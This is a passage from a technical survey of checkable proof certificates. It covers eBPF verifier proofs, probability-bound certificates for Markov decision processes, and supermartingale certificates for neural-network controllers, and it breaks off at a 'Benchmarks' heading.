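The shift copies the sign bit into every position, so w1 becomes 0 or −1. The AND keeps only the bits that are 1 in −134, so w1 becomes 0 or −134. The program exits at the first test if w1 is 0 and at the second if it is −134, so the last line never runs.

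The verifier can't establish this. After the AND, it records some bits as 0 and the others as unknown, but not that the unknown bits are all equal. Because −136 differs from −134 only in one of the unknown bits, the record allows −136. The verifier therefore follows the path to the last line, where it finds the forbidden read. Without BCF, it would reject the program there.

With BCF the kernel instead goes back over the path and writes each value as an exact formula. If s is the random number, then w1 is t = (s shifted right 31 places) AND −134, and the last line can run only if

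t ≤ −1 and t = −136.

The kernel saves its state and sends this condition to *user space*, the part of the system outside the kernel. There a solver called cvc5 proves that no value of s satisfies the condition. The proof has 715 steps and is 17,244 bytes long. The kernel checks the proof, drops the impossible path and accepts the program.

A person can make the same argument in a few sentences, but the proof is long because each step applies one of only 50 simple rules. One rule, for example, derives "A" from "A and B". The checker goes through the proof once, confirming that every step uses its rule correctly and that the conclusion is the one the kernel requested. In theory two rules would be enough, one that breaks arithmetic down into operations on single bits and one that combines two clauses into a new one. The others make proofs shorter. Since the rules don't depend on each other,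 a developer can add or review one without understanding the rest.

The kernel writes the condition itself and keeps its own copy, so the user can't substitute an easier one. Sun's *[PATCH RFC 16/17] bpf* (2025) lets the user either prove the fact the verifier got stuck on, such as a tighter limit on a memory address, or prove that the program can never take this path. In both cases the kernel compares the proof with a condition from its saved state.

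A limit on a memory address would help with a real program Sun analysed by hand, which records system calls. The program tests that a number is at most 499, then uses the number's lowest nine bits as a position in a 501-byte table entry. Because the test was on a copy of the number, the verifier's record still allows any position up to 511, and the verifier rejects a safe write. Sun argues that small improvements to the verifier would not easily fix cases like this.

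### What the framework costs and what it leaves in place

The proof checker has about 5,000 lines of code, while solvers have more than 500,000. In Sun's tests, proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 MB, and the checker validated the largest in about 3 seconds. SAT proofs for hardware checks can reach many gigabytes. BCF's proofs are probably much smaller because each covers only the last part of one path through a small program.

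With BCF, the kernel accepted 403 of 512 programs that the verifier had previously rejected, or 79%. Alexei Starovoitov, who helps maintain eBPF in Linux, noted that many of the failures he had looked at were similar. Sun said that the public collection has 1,588 files, many compiled from the same source code with different compiler settings, and that 512 remain after removing those that led the verifier through the same analysis. The 79% is therefore a share of compiled files, and a few common kinds of imprecision in the verifier's analysis may account for much of it.

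BCF makes the verifier more precise, but the operator still has to trust the whole verifier. BCF would not have caught the 2018 shift bug, because the verifier accepted that program on its own and so would not have requested a proof. The operator must also trust the new code that writes the conditions. The first set of patches alone changes about 1,400 lines of the verifier.

Requesting proofs on demand can also make them hard to reuse across kernel versions, because each proof establishes a condition that one run of one verifier produced. The verifier in another version may get stuck at a different point in the program, so the program's author can't count on shipping one proof that works on every machine. Whoever loads the program may need to have a solver available.

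Sun also proposes a way to reduce the verifier's work. At present, the verifier explores loops repeatedly until it has found every kind of state that can occur. The user could instead supply a set of states for each block of the program, and the kernel would check each block once to confirm that every step out of it leads into the next block's set. Together, these sets would form an inductive invariant, like the security office's set {D, C, W, X} for the cart. The verifier would request a proof only for steps it couldn't confirm itself.

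### Moving the whole search out of the kernel

Two other systems move the search for a proof out of the kernel. Nelson and colleagues built a prototype called Exoverifier (ExoBPF in their slides), in which the kernel would contain only a definition of safety and a checker for Lean proofs. One such checker has 1,730 lines. The team wrote a new verifier in Lean and proved once that every program it accepts is safe. The certificate for a program consists of this general proof and a short proof that the verifier accepts the program. A bug like the one from 2018 would show up as a failed proof.

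For Nelson and colleagues' example program, the general proof was 28 MB and took 7.5 seconds to check, while the short one was 8 kB and took 1.3 seconds. They suggest that the kernel could store the result of checking the general proof. At these speeds, checking a hundred such programs would then take a little over 2 minutes instead of almost 15. Exoverifier also lets users find the proof with a SAT solver, which can handle more programs but produces proofs that are larger and slower to check.

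Wu and colleagues designed VEP for programs that automatic tools can't handle, such as those with complicated loops. The programmer annotates the C code with facts, including an invariant for each loop. A verifier in user space proves these facts, and a special compiler carries the facts and proofs over into the eBPF program. A small checker in the kernel then verifies both. Proofs are long even for simple facts. For example, VEP needs 138 lines to prove that a number from 0 to 99 is between 0 and 100 after the program adds 1. Ten sample programs from the Linux kernel, with 618 lines of C and 76 lines of annotations, produced 64,840 lines of proof.

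| | BCF | Exoverifier | VEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kernel | Built-in verifier and proof checker | Safety definition and Lean checker | Proof checker for eBPF code |
| Extra work for the author | None | None with the automatic methods | Annotations in the C code |
| Certificate | 168 bytes to 8.4 MB | 28 MB shared, plus 8 kB | About 6,500 lines per Linux sample |
| Checking time | Up to about 3 s | 7.5 s shared, plus 1.3 s | 8.4 ms per Linux sample |

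The times come from different programs and computers, so the comparison is rough. Wu and colleagues also ran the built-in verifier on the Linux samples, and it took less than 1 millisecond on average. VEP's advantage is that it accepts more programs. It accepted all ten string-handling functions in one test, which rely on loops, while the built-in verifier accepted three. Wu and colleagues wrote the annotations themselves, and they compared VEP with the verifier in Linux 5.15, released in 2021.

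They describe the checker as the only component that must be trusted, but it also relies on their descriptions of the functions that eBPF programs can call in the kernel. They wrote these descriptions from the official documentation. If one is wrong, an accepted program could still misuse the function.

Fink regards this shared safety policy as a central design problem. The policy must cover instructions, kernel functions and resources, and keep up with changes to the kernel. Fink's prototype uses certificates that contain facts about each loop, such as how a counter relates to the end of a packet. The kernel's checker confirms that these facts form an inductive invariant strong enough to prove every memory access safe. Early experiments suggest that this works particularly well for larger programs, on which the built-in verifier explores many paths. The prototype supports only some eBPF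 programs so far.

### The patches in 2026

Starovoitov's first reply to Sun, in November 2025, began "This is not a review yet." Sun's *[PATCH RFC 02/17] bpf* sets up the checker's main loop but has only placeholders for the rules, which later patch sets were to add. The last patch would make the feature available only to privileged users.

The kernel does not appear to have adopted BCF yet. Fink's proposal for a talk at the Linux Plumbers Conference in October 2026 describes a kernel that still finds its proofs itself, and lists BCF among research designs. eBPF developers have continued to improve the built-in analysis. The programme of their May workshop, bpfconf (2026), includes a talk on improving the verifier's checks for branches that can never run, the kind of obstacle in Sun's example. None of the talk titles mentions BCF, although developers may have discussed the patches elsewhere.

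### Several tenants on one machine

The kernel's check protects the kernel, but it doesn't protect the machine's users from each other. Cloud providers often run programs for several customers, or *tenants*, on the same computer. On Linux, a process with the right permissions can load eBPF programs that read other processes' memory, send them signals or change what they receive from the kernel. Patel and colleagues describe an attack on the program that manages containers, the separate environments in which tenants' software runs. Without breaking any of the verifier's rules, the attacker's eBPF program waits until the manager reads a file, then swaps in a false configuration that gives the attacker's container administrator rights.

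Their tool, KrakenGuard, runs in user space with permission to load programs, and tenants submit their programs to it. Each program has a policy that lists the kernel functions it may call, the tables it may use and the parts of a packet it may read or change. KrakenGuard tests the program against its policy by *symbolic execution*, which replaces the inputs with symbols and follows every possible path. The test usually takes less than 30 seconds. KrakenGuard also checks whether programs could interfere with each other, for example by accessing the same memory.

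Checking programs in advance can let them run faster. Tenants' programs normally run on a virtual network connection, which keeps them apart, but in a test by Patel and colleagues this reduced throughput by more than 40% compared with running directly on the machine's own connection. KrakenGuard allows the direct connection by checking beforehand that the programs can't interfere with each other.

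KrakenGuard is a central verifier in the sense of the first section, so the operator and all the tenants depend on it and on KLEE, the symbolic execution program it uses. With certificates, each tenant could prove that its own program obeys its policy, and a small checker could confirm this before loading. Some rules, such as a ban on a kernel function, don't need a certificate, because searching the program for calls to that function is enough. A rule such as "change only packets addressed to this tenant" needs one, because whether it holds depends on the path the program takes. A certificate that listed every path might take as long to check as KrakenGuard takes now. To be faster to check, it would need invariants that cover many paths at once, as VEP's loop annotations do.

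A tenant's own requirement, that no other program reads or changes its data, is harder to certify because it depends on every program on the machine. Checking every pair among 20 programs would take 190 comparisons. It is simpler to give each tenant separate tables and packets, and to require each program to come with a certificate that it stays within its own tenant's share. A new program then needs only one new certificate, and the existing ones remain valid.

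If the operator's machine checks these certificates, the tenants still have to trust the operator. To check the certificates itself, a tenant would need the other tenants' programs, which those tenants may not want to reveal. It would also need evidence that the machine runs those programs and no others.

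## Probability limits: checking a bound state by state

The kernel's check on a program ends in yes or no. Other parties need a numerical limit, such as "the chance of a crash is at most p" or "the expected cost is at most c". The hospital's insurer had a certificate of this kind, but it gave only an upper limit for one fixed policy. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) give certificates for upper and lower limits in any finite MDP, whether or not the policy is fixed, in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*. They also added these certificates to an existing verification tool, wrote a checker and proved it correct.

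### One inequality per state

Let T be the set of target states, for example all crash states, and let x be a list with one number between 0 and 1 for each state. The *Bellman operator* B turns this list into a new one. A target state gets the number 1. Any other state s gets

B(x)(s) = the largest value, over all actions a available in s, of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′),

where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The sum is simply the average value of the next state. Because the formula takes the largest average, it describes the policy most likely to reach the target, and the operator's full name is B_max. Its counterpart B_min takes the smallest average and describes the policy least likely to reach the target. Under a fixed policy each state has only one action, so the two operators are the same.

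A *fixed point* is a list that B leaves unchanged. The true probabilities of reaching the target form a fixed point, but there can be others. For example, a list of 1s is always a fixed point, since an average of 1s is 1. The true probabilities are the least fixed point, meaning no other fixed point has a smaller number in any state.

The certificate for an upper limit relies on a rule called *fixed-point induction*:

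if B(x) ≤ x, then the least fixed point of B is ≤ x,

where ≤ must hold in every state. A party that has confirmed B(x) ≤ x therefore knows that x(s) is an upper limit on the probability of reaching the target from s, for all states s at once. The rule is part of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which covers every *monotone* operator, meaning one whose output never gets smaller when its input gets larger.

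For B there is also a direct proof. Applying B once to a list of 0s gives 1 in the target states and 0 elsewhere, which is the chance of being at the target after no steps. Each further application allows one more step. The list of 0s is ≤ x, so monotonicity gives B(0) ≤ B(x), and the party has checked that B(x) ≤ x. Therefore B(0) ≤ x, and repeating the argument shows that every later list is ≤ x too. The chance of reaching the target from s within n steps is therefore at most x(s) for every n, so the chance of ever reaching it is also at most x(s).

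A certificate for B_max covers every policy the model allows, so it stays valid when the operator installs a new policy. But the limit may be too weak to be useful. If the hospital cart is allowed to enter the restricted room on every departure, the worst policy sends it there each time, and the cart eventually crashes with probability 1, because the room leads only to a crash or back to the dock.

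### Why lower limits need ranks

The logistics desk might require that the cart reach the ward with probability at least 0.9. Reversing the inequality and checking that x ≤ B(x) can let false claims pass.

Suppose that the corridor leads to the ward with probability 0.5 and otherwise to a lift that is out of order, where the cart waits forever. The true probability of reaching the ward is 0.5. A prover could claim that the cart is certain to arrive and give every state the value 1:

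- Corridor: the average is 0.5·1 + 0.5·1 = 1, and the claimed value is 1.
- Lift: the next state is the lift again, with value 1, and the claimed value is 1.

Both inequalities hold, but the lift's value is supported only by itself. In general, x ≤ B(x) proves only that x is at most the *greatest* fixed point of B, which here is the list of 1s.

The remedy is to give each state a second number, its *rank*, which is a whole number or infinity. Outside the target, the rank must be at least 1 more than the lowest rank among the possible next states. Every state with a value above 0 must also have a finite rank, which proves that some path leads from it to the target. The classical ranking function from the cart example had to decrease at every possible step, but here one possible next state with a lower rank is enough, so the cart can sometimes have to retry.

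The lift's only next state is the lift itself, so its rank r would have to satisfy r ≥ 1 + r. Only infinity does, and the lift's value must therefore be 0. The corridor's value can then be at most 0.5, which is the right answer:

| State | Value | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Ward (target) | 1 | 0 |
| Corridor | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lift | 0 | infinity |

Under a fixed policy, ranks always prevent false claims. To see why, suppose some claimed values are too high. Among the states with the largest excess over the true value, pick one with the lowest rank. It isn't a target state, because the true value there is 1. Its claimed value is at most the average of the next states' claimed values, and its true value equals the average of their true values, so its excess is at most their average excess. None of them has a larger excess, so they all have the same excess. But one of them has a lower rank, which contradicts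 the choice of state.

### Policies that can circle forever

Checking a bound is harder if the policy has not been fixed. Suppose the cart is at a jammed door and can either push or wait. If it pushes, it gets through to the ward with probability 0.5 and otherwise breaks down for good. If it waits, it stays where it is. Under any policy, the cart reaches the ward with probability at most 0.5.

A prover could again claim the value 1 at the door. Pushing gives an average of 0.5 and waiting gives 1, so B_max returns 1 and the inequality holds. A rank of 1 also seems justified, since the cart can reach the ward in one step. But the value relies on waiting, while the rank relies on pushing. Chatterjee and colleagues use a model with these properties as a counterexample, in which every value from 0.5 to 1 is a fixed point.

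The door with its waiting action is an *end component*, a part of the model in which a policy can stay forever and get from any state to any other. According to *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024), calculations that approach the answer from above can end at a wrong value only in models with end components.

Chatterjee and colleagues solve this by letting the rank use only actions whose average next value is at least the claimed value x(s). If the door's claimed value is 1, only waiting qualifies, so the rank has to be infinite and the checker rejects the claim. If the claimed value is 0.5, pushing also qualifies, the rank can be 1, and the certificate passes.

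The certificate could also name one action per state, which would let the party check the resulting fixed policy. This would make the certificate longer, and the policy is already implicit in the values and ranks. In each state, this policy takes the supporting action that can lead to the lowest rank.

Earlier certificates often avoided the problem. *Farkas certificates and minimal witnesses for probabilistic reachability constraints* (Funke, Jantsch and Baier, 2019) uses systems of linear inequalities, but its method covers only models without end components. A later proposal removed this restriction by also certifying a full decomposition into largest end components. With ranks, the party needs at most one additional number per state.

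### The four cases

A party can ask for an upper or a lower limit, and it can ask that every policy meet the limit or that at least one does. The last column shows which values at the jammed door the checker accepts, when the target is the ward:

| Claim | Check on the values | Check on the ranks | Accepted at the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every policy: at most x | B_max(x) ≤ x | none | 0.5 or more |
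| Some policy: at most x | B_min(x) ≤ x | none | any value |
| Every policy: at least x | x ≤ B_min(x) | finite where x > 0; every action can lead to a lower rank | only 0 |
| Some policy: at least x | x ≤ B_max(x) | finite where x > 0; some supporting action can lead to a lower rank | 0.5 or less |

Accepting any value in the second row is correct, because a cart that always waits reaches the ward with probability 0, and any probability is an upper limit on 0. For the same reason, no positive lower limit holds for every policy. Without the ranks, the third row would allow any value, because the state where the cart has broken down could also have the value 1.

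Parties that check one deployed policy need only two of these cases, an upper and a lower limit, with one action per state. A party that wants the system to avoid something also has less to check than one that wants it to achieve something. For example, "the cart stays free of crashes with probability at least 0.975" means the same as "the cart crashes with probability at most 0.025", which is an upper limit and so needs no ranks.

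Certificates showing only that some policy meets a requirement can mislead when several parties hold them, because each may rely on a different policy. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and colleagues, 2025) provides certificates for several requirements that one policy must meet together.

A certificate for an upper limit can also cover policies that nobody considered when the prover produced it. Any action whose average next value is at most x(s) preserves the limit, so every policy made up of such actions meets it. If the hospital changes the cart's policy, the insurer can test the new actions against its old list, and it needs a new certificate only if one of them fails. Baier, Cauquil and colleagues (2026) develop this idea in *Towards Actionable Strategy Certificates in Stochastic Parity Games* for models in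 which an opponent controls some of the choices. They use certificates for staying in a safe region to describe many acceptable policies, from which a system can choose while running.

### Expected costs

For costs, the operator gives target states the value 0 and every other state its own cost plus the average value of the next state. An upper limit again passes the check if applying the operator doesn't increase any value. Whether passing the check is enough depends on the cost of a run that never reaches the target.

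For a run that never reaches the goal, one convention counts only the cost that the run accumulates, and then the check is enough. The other convention, which tool competitions use, sets the cost to infinity. Suppose a party pays for the cart's electricity and a waiting cart uses none. At the broken lift, the value 0 passes the check because 0 ≥ 0 + 0, but the true cost under the second convention is infinite. Under that convention, the certificate therefore needs ranks in every state with a finite value. The logistics desk didn't need ranks in the first example because it counted steps, and no finite value satisfies x ≥ 1 + x.

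Lower limits on costs have a different weakness. If a state costs 1 per visit and the cart leaves it for the target with probability 0.5 each time, the expected cost is 2, but infinity also passes the check because infinity is at most 1 + 0.5·infinity. Chatterjee and colleagues accept an infinite value only with a proof that the run may miss the target. Finite values need no such proof, so for costs, the upper limits are usually the ones that need ranks.

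A party has to choose the convention as part of its requirement. Under the first convention, a cart can park forever without that counting against the limit.

### Finding the numbers, and how rounding spoils them

Probabilistic model checkers, the tools that calculate these probabilities, mostly use *value iteration*, which starts with a list of 0s and usually applies B until the numbers change by less than a chosen threshold. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019) note in *Optimistic Value Iteration* that this gives only lower limits. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* that, with this usual stopping rule, the result can be arbitrarily wrong however small the threshold is.

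Suppose that a machine fails in each step with probability one in ten million, retires safely with the same probability, and otherwise carries on. It fails eventually with probability 0.5. The first round of value iteration changes only the failed state's value, to 1, and the second changes the machine's value from 0 to 0.0000001. If the tool stops when changes fall below one in a million, it ends here and reports that failure is almost impossible. A party that asked for a certificate would notice the error, because one more application of B almost doubles 0.0000001, so that value fails the check as an upper limit.

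Researchers have developed sound replacements, but these can go wrong too. Kohlen and colleagues found that the published pseudocode for one of them has an omission that causes problems on only 1 of 78 benchmark models. They also found that the model checker mcsta ran forever on some inputs when calculating expected rewards.

One replacement is *interval iteration*, which runs value iteration from a list of 0s and from a list of 1s at the same time and stops when the two are close. The tool first collapses the end components so that both lists approach the same fixed point. Every lower list satisfies x ≤ B(x) and every upper list satisfies B(x) ≤ x, so the lists already provide the values for a certificate. The tool finds the ranks separately, working backwards from the target. Hartmanns and Kaminski's method calculates a lower limit, guesses an upper limit just above it, and then proves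 the guess, which amounts to finding a certificate.

This works with exact arithmetic, but tools usually calculate with floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits and round the rest. Near the answer, x and B(x) differ by so little that rounding can reverse the inequality. For example, if a state leads to the target with probability 1/3 and to a dead end otherwise, a program that rounds to three decimals would give 0.333 as the upper limit. A checker that uses exact fractions would reject the certificate because 0.333 is slightly less than 1/3.

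One of the two remedies Chatterjee and colleagues try is *safe rounding*. The program rounds up when it approaches from above and down when it approaches from below, which gives limits of 0.334 and 0.333 here. However, the rounding errors can keep the two lists apart, so the calculation may take longer or never finish. A certificate can also still fail, because Storm, the model checker they extended, first rounds the model's own probabilities to the nearest floating-point number.

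The second remedy, *smoothing*, moves each value only part of the way:

new x = γ·x + (1 − γ)·B(x), with γ between 0 and 1.

This doesn't weaken the check, because the smoothed operator lowers a value exactly when B does. In the example, with γ = 0.5 and ordinary rounding, the upper limit goes from 1 to 0.667, 0.5, 0.417 and so on, and stops at 0.334. Plain iteration jumps to 0.333 in one step, which is too low to be a valid upper limit. Smoothing keeps x and B(x) apart for longer, which leaves room for rounding errors but slows the calculation.

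### Certificates in Storm

Chatterjee and colleagues tested their certificates on 447 benchmark problems. For each one, Storm had to find lower and upper limits that differed by at most one part in a million in every state. It could use four processor cores and 16 GB of memory for up to 15 minutes.

The experiments compared seven variants of interval iteration with *policy iteration*, which repeatedly improves a policy and solves the equations for its values exactly. All certificates from exact policy iteration were valid. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid ones, and both remedies reduced their number. The best variant combined safe rounding with light smoothing (γ = 0.05). Together, this variant and exact policy iteration solved and certified 396 of the 447 problems (89%). Each succeeded on many problems where the other failed, so a prover would benefit from having both.

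Producing certificates typically at most doubled the running time of exact policy iteration, and often added much less. It typically made interval iteration 1.5 to 4 times as slow, partly because of the smoothing. Certificates for models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while Storm usually timed out on models with more than 10 million. Checking the certificates also helped the team find bugs in their additions to Storm.

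The team proved in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, that every certificate meeting the conditions is correct, and generated the checker from the verified definitions. The checker calculates with exact fractions. While working on the proofs, the team also found and fixed a mistake in their handwritten argument about maximal expected rewards.

This checker took a few seconds for models with up to about 100,000 states and usually less than 30 seconds for up to about a million. Most of that time went into reading the model and the certificate from text files. Adding this check to exact policy iteration with certificates roughly doubled the running time and caused more problems to hit the time or memory limit.

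Checking takes relatively much less time than this in hardware verification, where it added 34% to the winning tool's running time in 2024. One likely reason is that a circuit compactly describes a huge number of states, and the model checker has to search for an invariant. Storm and the checker both work through an explicit list of states and transitions, so the checker has to read everything that Storm had to read.

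Kohlen and colleagues instead verified the solver itself. They proved interval iteration correct in Isabelle/HOL, including its safe rounding, and the program they derived from the proof is about as fast as leading unverified tools. A party that trusts this program needs no certificates, but if it doesn't want to rely on somebody else's computer, it has to repeat the whole calculation.

### The model file and the length of the certificate

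Storm generates the explicit list of states from a short description in a modelling language such as PRISM. Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify this step or the export and parsing of files. As with the insurer's inequalities, the party should generate the list from its own copy of the description, ideally with two independent tools. Otherwise a prover could lower one probability among millions and certify the altered model.

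A new binary file format for explicit models, described in *UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026), could make this easier. Storm, PRISM and mcsta all support it. In the paper's tests on 36 models, Storm loaded UMB files much faster than files in its own text format, and faster than it could build the models from a description. This suggests that parsing need not remain the bottleneck, although the verified checker would need a reader for the format. UMB can store exact fractions and attach a number to every state, which is all that a certificate for an upper limit needs. When its developers tested the tools against each other, they found many subtle differences in how the tools read and wrote models, so two tools may not generate the same list.

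The certificate's length is harder to reduce. The requirement "the chance of a crash is at most 0.025" fits on one line, but its certificate has an entry for every state. For a model with a million states, the certificate for an upper limit contains a million values, and the certificate for a lower limit also contains a million ranks. If ten parties have ten requirements, each party receives a list of this length and has to read the same model. In a system with many independent parts, the number of states is the product of the number of states in each part, so the list would be too long to write down.

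The prover can shorten some certificates by leaving out states that hardly affect the result, and the checker can fill in default values for them. For any state, 1 is a valid value in an upper limit, because no average exceeds 1, and 0 is a valid value in a lower limit. If the cart reaches some part of the building only once in a million trips, giving every state there a crash probability of 1 raises the overall limit by at most one in a million. Funke, Jantsch and Baier study how to find small parts of a model that are enough to prove a lower limit.

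This helps only if most of the probability is in a few states. Chatterjee and colleagues want to extend their certificates to symbolic methods, which describe many states with one formula, as the witness circuits do for hardware. A model that includes exact positions and speeds has infinitely many states, so its certificate has to be a formula or program that calculates a value for any state.

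## Learned controllers: certificates that are cheap to state and costly to check

The position and speed of a real hospital cart vary continuously, and engineers often train the cart's controller by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the policy to collect more reward. The resulting policy is usually a *neural network*, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers that takes the position and speed and returns a steering command. The certificate is then a function V that gives a value for any state.

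### The safety rule and its proof

The rule behind the insurer's table carries over. Suppose that a function V meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From every other state, the average value of V after one step is at most its present value.

Then the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from a start state s is at most V(s).

The insurer's argument proves this too. If the system stops when it first enters an unsafe state, the average value of V after any number of steps is at most V(s). V is at least 1 on every run that has become unsafe and is never negative, so the chance of having become unsafe is at most V(s).

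*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) calls the safe region in this rule a stochastic invariant, because the system has only a limited probability of leaving it. If V is 0 inside the region and 1 outside, the third condition rules out every step that leaves the region, and the rule becomes the security office's inductive invariant.

For example, suppose a cart is x metres from its charger in a straight corridor, with a staircase 10 metres from the charger. The floor is slippery, so each step changes x by a random amount, equally likely to be anywhere between −2 and +1. The cart starts at x = 3, stops when x is 0 or less, and falls if x reaches 10.

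One certificate is V(x) = (x + 2)/12. V is never negative, because the cart can't get past −2, and it reaches 1 at the staircase. The cart's average step is −0.5, so V decreases by an average of about 0.04 per step. V starts at 5/12, so the cart falls with probability at most 42%.

A better certificate is V(x) = e^(1.5(x − 10)), which also reaches 1 at the staircase. A step of size w multiplies this V by e^(1.5w), and the average of that factor over all steps from −2 to +1 is

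(e^1.5 − e^−3) / 4.5 ≈ 0.985.

The factor is below 1, so V decreases on average from every position. At the start V is e^−10.5, which limits the chance of a fall to about 1 in 36,000. A prover who replaced 1.5 with 1.6 to claim a smaller chance would fail the check, because the average factor would be 1.02.

One short calculation covered every position in the corridor because the cart's movement and V have simple formulas. When the policy is a neural network, there is usually no such shortcut.

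### Requirements beyond safety

Some parties want more than safety. The logistics desk might require that the cart keep returning to its charger forever. Verifiers handle such requirements with an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that follows the run and records the relevant events. This replaces the original requirement with a simpler one, that the automaton visit certain marked states infinitely often.

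Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, certify this requirement with two functions. The first, a safety function, shows that the system stays in some region with probability at least p. The second must fall by a fixed amount on average whenever the system is in the region but not at a marked state, and may rise by a limited amount at marked states. A run that stays in the region therefore keeps returning to the marked states, so the requirement holds with probability at least p.

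Their main example has the same random steps as the cart above, but this cart gets stuck if x ever exceeds 100, and x must be 0 or less infinitely often. The safety function is −9 + 5x/16. It is at most −8 at the start and falls by 5/32 per step on average, and each step changes it by a bounded amount. A separate theorem about such functions shows that the probability that it ever reaches 0 is at most e^−10, or about 0.005%. The second function is 183.5 + 0.75x while the cart is away from the target, and it falls by 3/8 per step on average.

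Abate, Giacobbe and Roy give a more general method, which covers every requirement that doesn't depend on how a run begins. It combines a stochastic invariant, a region the run stays in with at least a stated probability, with any certificate for proving that a requirement holds with probability 1. In their example, a gambler starts with 10 coins, wins a coin with probability 0.51 or loses one with probability 0.49 at each step, and stops at 0. The gambler goes broke with probability 0.670. To prove a lower bound, the prover picks a ceiling, such as 50 coins. The gambler stays below 50 forever with probability 0.62 and, in that case, is certain to go broke, so 0.62 is a lower bound. A ceiling of 100 coins raises it to 0.664. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy prove that a suitable region always exists, however close to the true probability the party wants the bound to be.

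The certificates of Henzinger and colleagues are incomplete, meaning a requirement can hold without having one. *Complete ω-regular Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) closed this gap for systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end. In these systems, every requirement of this kind that holds with probability 1 has a certificate, and a probability limit can be certified to within an arbitrarily small error. The result doesn't include a method for finding the certificate functions, and it doesn't cover continuous quantities such as position or speed.

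### One program proposes, another checks

For neural network policies, researchers often make V a neural network too. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes the general pattern, in which one program trains V to meet the conditions at sample states and a second program checks V against the full model. The guarantee depends only on this check. The main alternative is to approximate the continuous model with a finite one and run a model checker such as Storm on it, but the finite model quickly becomes too large.

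Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, built such a loop for requirements of the form "reach the goal without first entering an unsafe state, with probability at least ρ". It has four stages:

1. An ordinary reinforcement learning program trains a policy, with no guarantee.
2. The *learner* trains V, with a penalty for each sample state at which V breaks a condition. It also adjusts the policy.
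3. The *verifier* checks the conditions everywhere. Where a check is inconclusive, it looks more closely.
4. If some state really breaks a condition, the verifier returns it to the learner as a counterexample, and the loop goes back to the second stage. Otherwise V is a certificate.

If the prover finds a certificate for the insurer and then runs the loop again for the logistics desk, the learner may change the policy in the second run, which would invalidate the insurer's certificate. The prover must therefore either train all the certificates together or freeze the policy after finding the first.

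The networks for V and for the policy each have three hidden layers of 128 neurons. For a system with two state variables, each network has about 33,500 parameters, or roughly 134 kilobytes at four bytes per parameter. The certificate is small, but a party can't tell by looking at the parameters whether V falls on average from every state.

### Checking V cell by cell

The verifier divides the state space into small cells and tests the centre of each. To extend the result to the rest of each cell, it uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that changing a function's input by some distance changes its output by at most L times that distance.

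Suppose that a state x lies at most τ from the centre c of its cell. The argument then follows the error through one step:

- The policy's action at x differs from its action at c by at most L_π·τ, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant.
- State and action together therefore differ by at most (1 + L_π)·τ.
- For the same random disturbance, the next states differ by at most L_f·(1 + L_π)·τ, where L_f is the constant of the model's equations of motion.
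- The values of V at the two next states differ by at most K·τ, where K = L_V·L_f·(1 + L_π) and L_V is the constant of V.

The verifier can therefore confirm the condition for the whole cell with one test:

average of V one step after c < lowest value of V in the cell − K·τ.

Both quantities in this test are hard to compute exactly, so the verifier uses safe estimates. For the lowest value, it passes a range of inputs through the network layer by layer to get a range that is certain to contain every output. For the average, it divides the random disturbances into cells too, multiplies an upper limit on V in each cell by the cell's probability, and adds the results.

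If the average is 0.05 below the lowest value and K is 10, the test fails at τ = 0.01, where K·τ is 0.1, and passes at τ = 0.004, where K·τ is 0.04. V may therefore still be correct when the test fails at a coarse mesh. The verifier of Badings and colleagues splits the cells that fail into smaller ones and retests only those. If it finds a violation that no splitting can repair, it stops splitting and returns all the violations to the learner.

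The number of cells grows very quickly with the number of state variables, or dimensions. The table shows this for cells of side 0.01, when every variable runs from 0 to 1. The last column assumes a computer that tests a million cells per second, which is only an illustration:

| Dimensions | Cells | Time for one check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.0001 s |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.01 s |
| 3 | 1 million | 1 s |
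| 4 | 100 million | 100 s |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 12 days |
| 12 | 10^24 | over 30 billion years |

A drone needs twelve dimensions for its position, velocity, orientation and rotation. In practice the number of cells grows even faster, because Badings and colleagues measure distance by adding up the differences in all the variables, so cells must also become narrower as dimensions are added. At τ = 0.01, their cells have side 0.01 in two dimensions but 0.005 in four, so four dimensions require 1.6 billion cells instead of the 100 million needed at side 0.01. Each new dimension adds only 128 numbers to the certificate.

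### Why high probabilities need a finer mesh

Badings and colleagues scale V so that it is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, where ρ is the required probability. V must therefore rise from 1 to 10 for a probability of 90%, and from 1 to a million for 99.9999%. If the start and the unsafe states are a distance of 1 apart, L_V must be at least 9 for 90% and at least 999,999 for 99.9999%. K grows in proportion to L_V, so a larger L_V requires smaller cells.

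To fix this, they train the logarithm of V instead, which needs to rise only from 0 to 2.3 for 90%, and to 13.8 for 99.9999%. The condition on the average becomes that the logarithm of the average of V after one step must be below the logarithm of the present V. In one example with ρ = 99.99%, this allows cells more than 60 times as wide, so a two-dimensional grid needs about 1/3,600 as many.

Badings and colleagues also calculate smaller Lipschitz constants. Finding a neural network's best constant is intractable, so verifiers use an upper bound, usually the product of the largest stretch in each layer. This overestimates because the input that one layer stretches most may not be the one that the next layer stretches most. By giving each neuron its own weight and treating part of each layer as a linear map, they lower the bound for a small example network from 10 to 4.

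### Benchmarks

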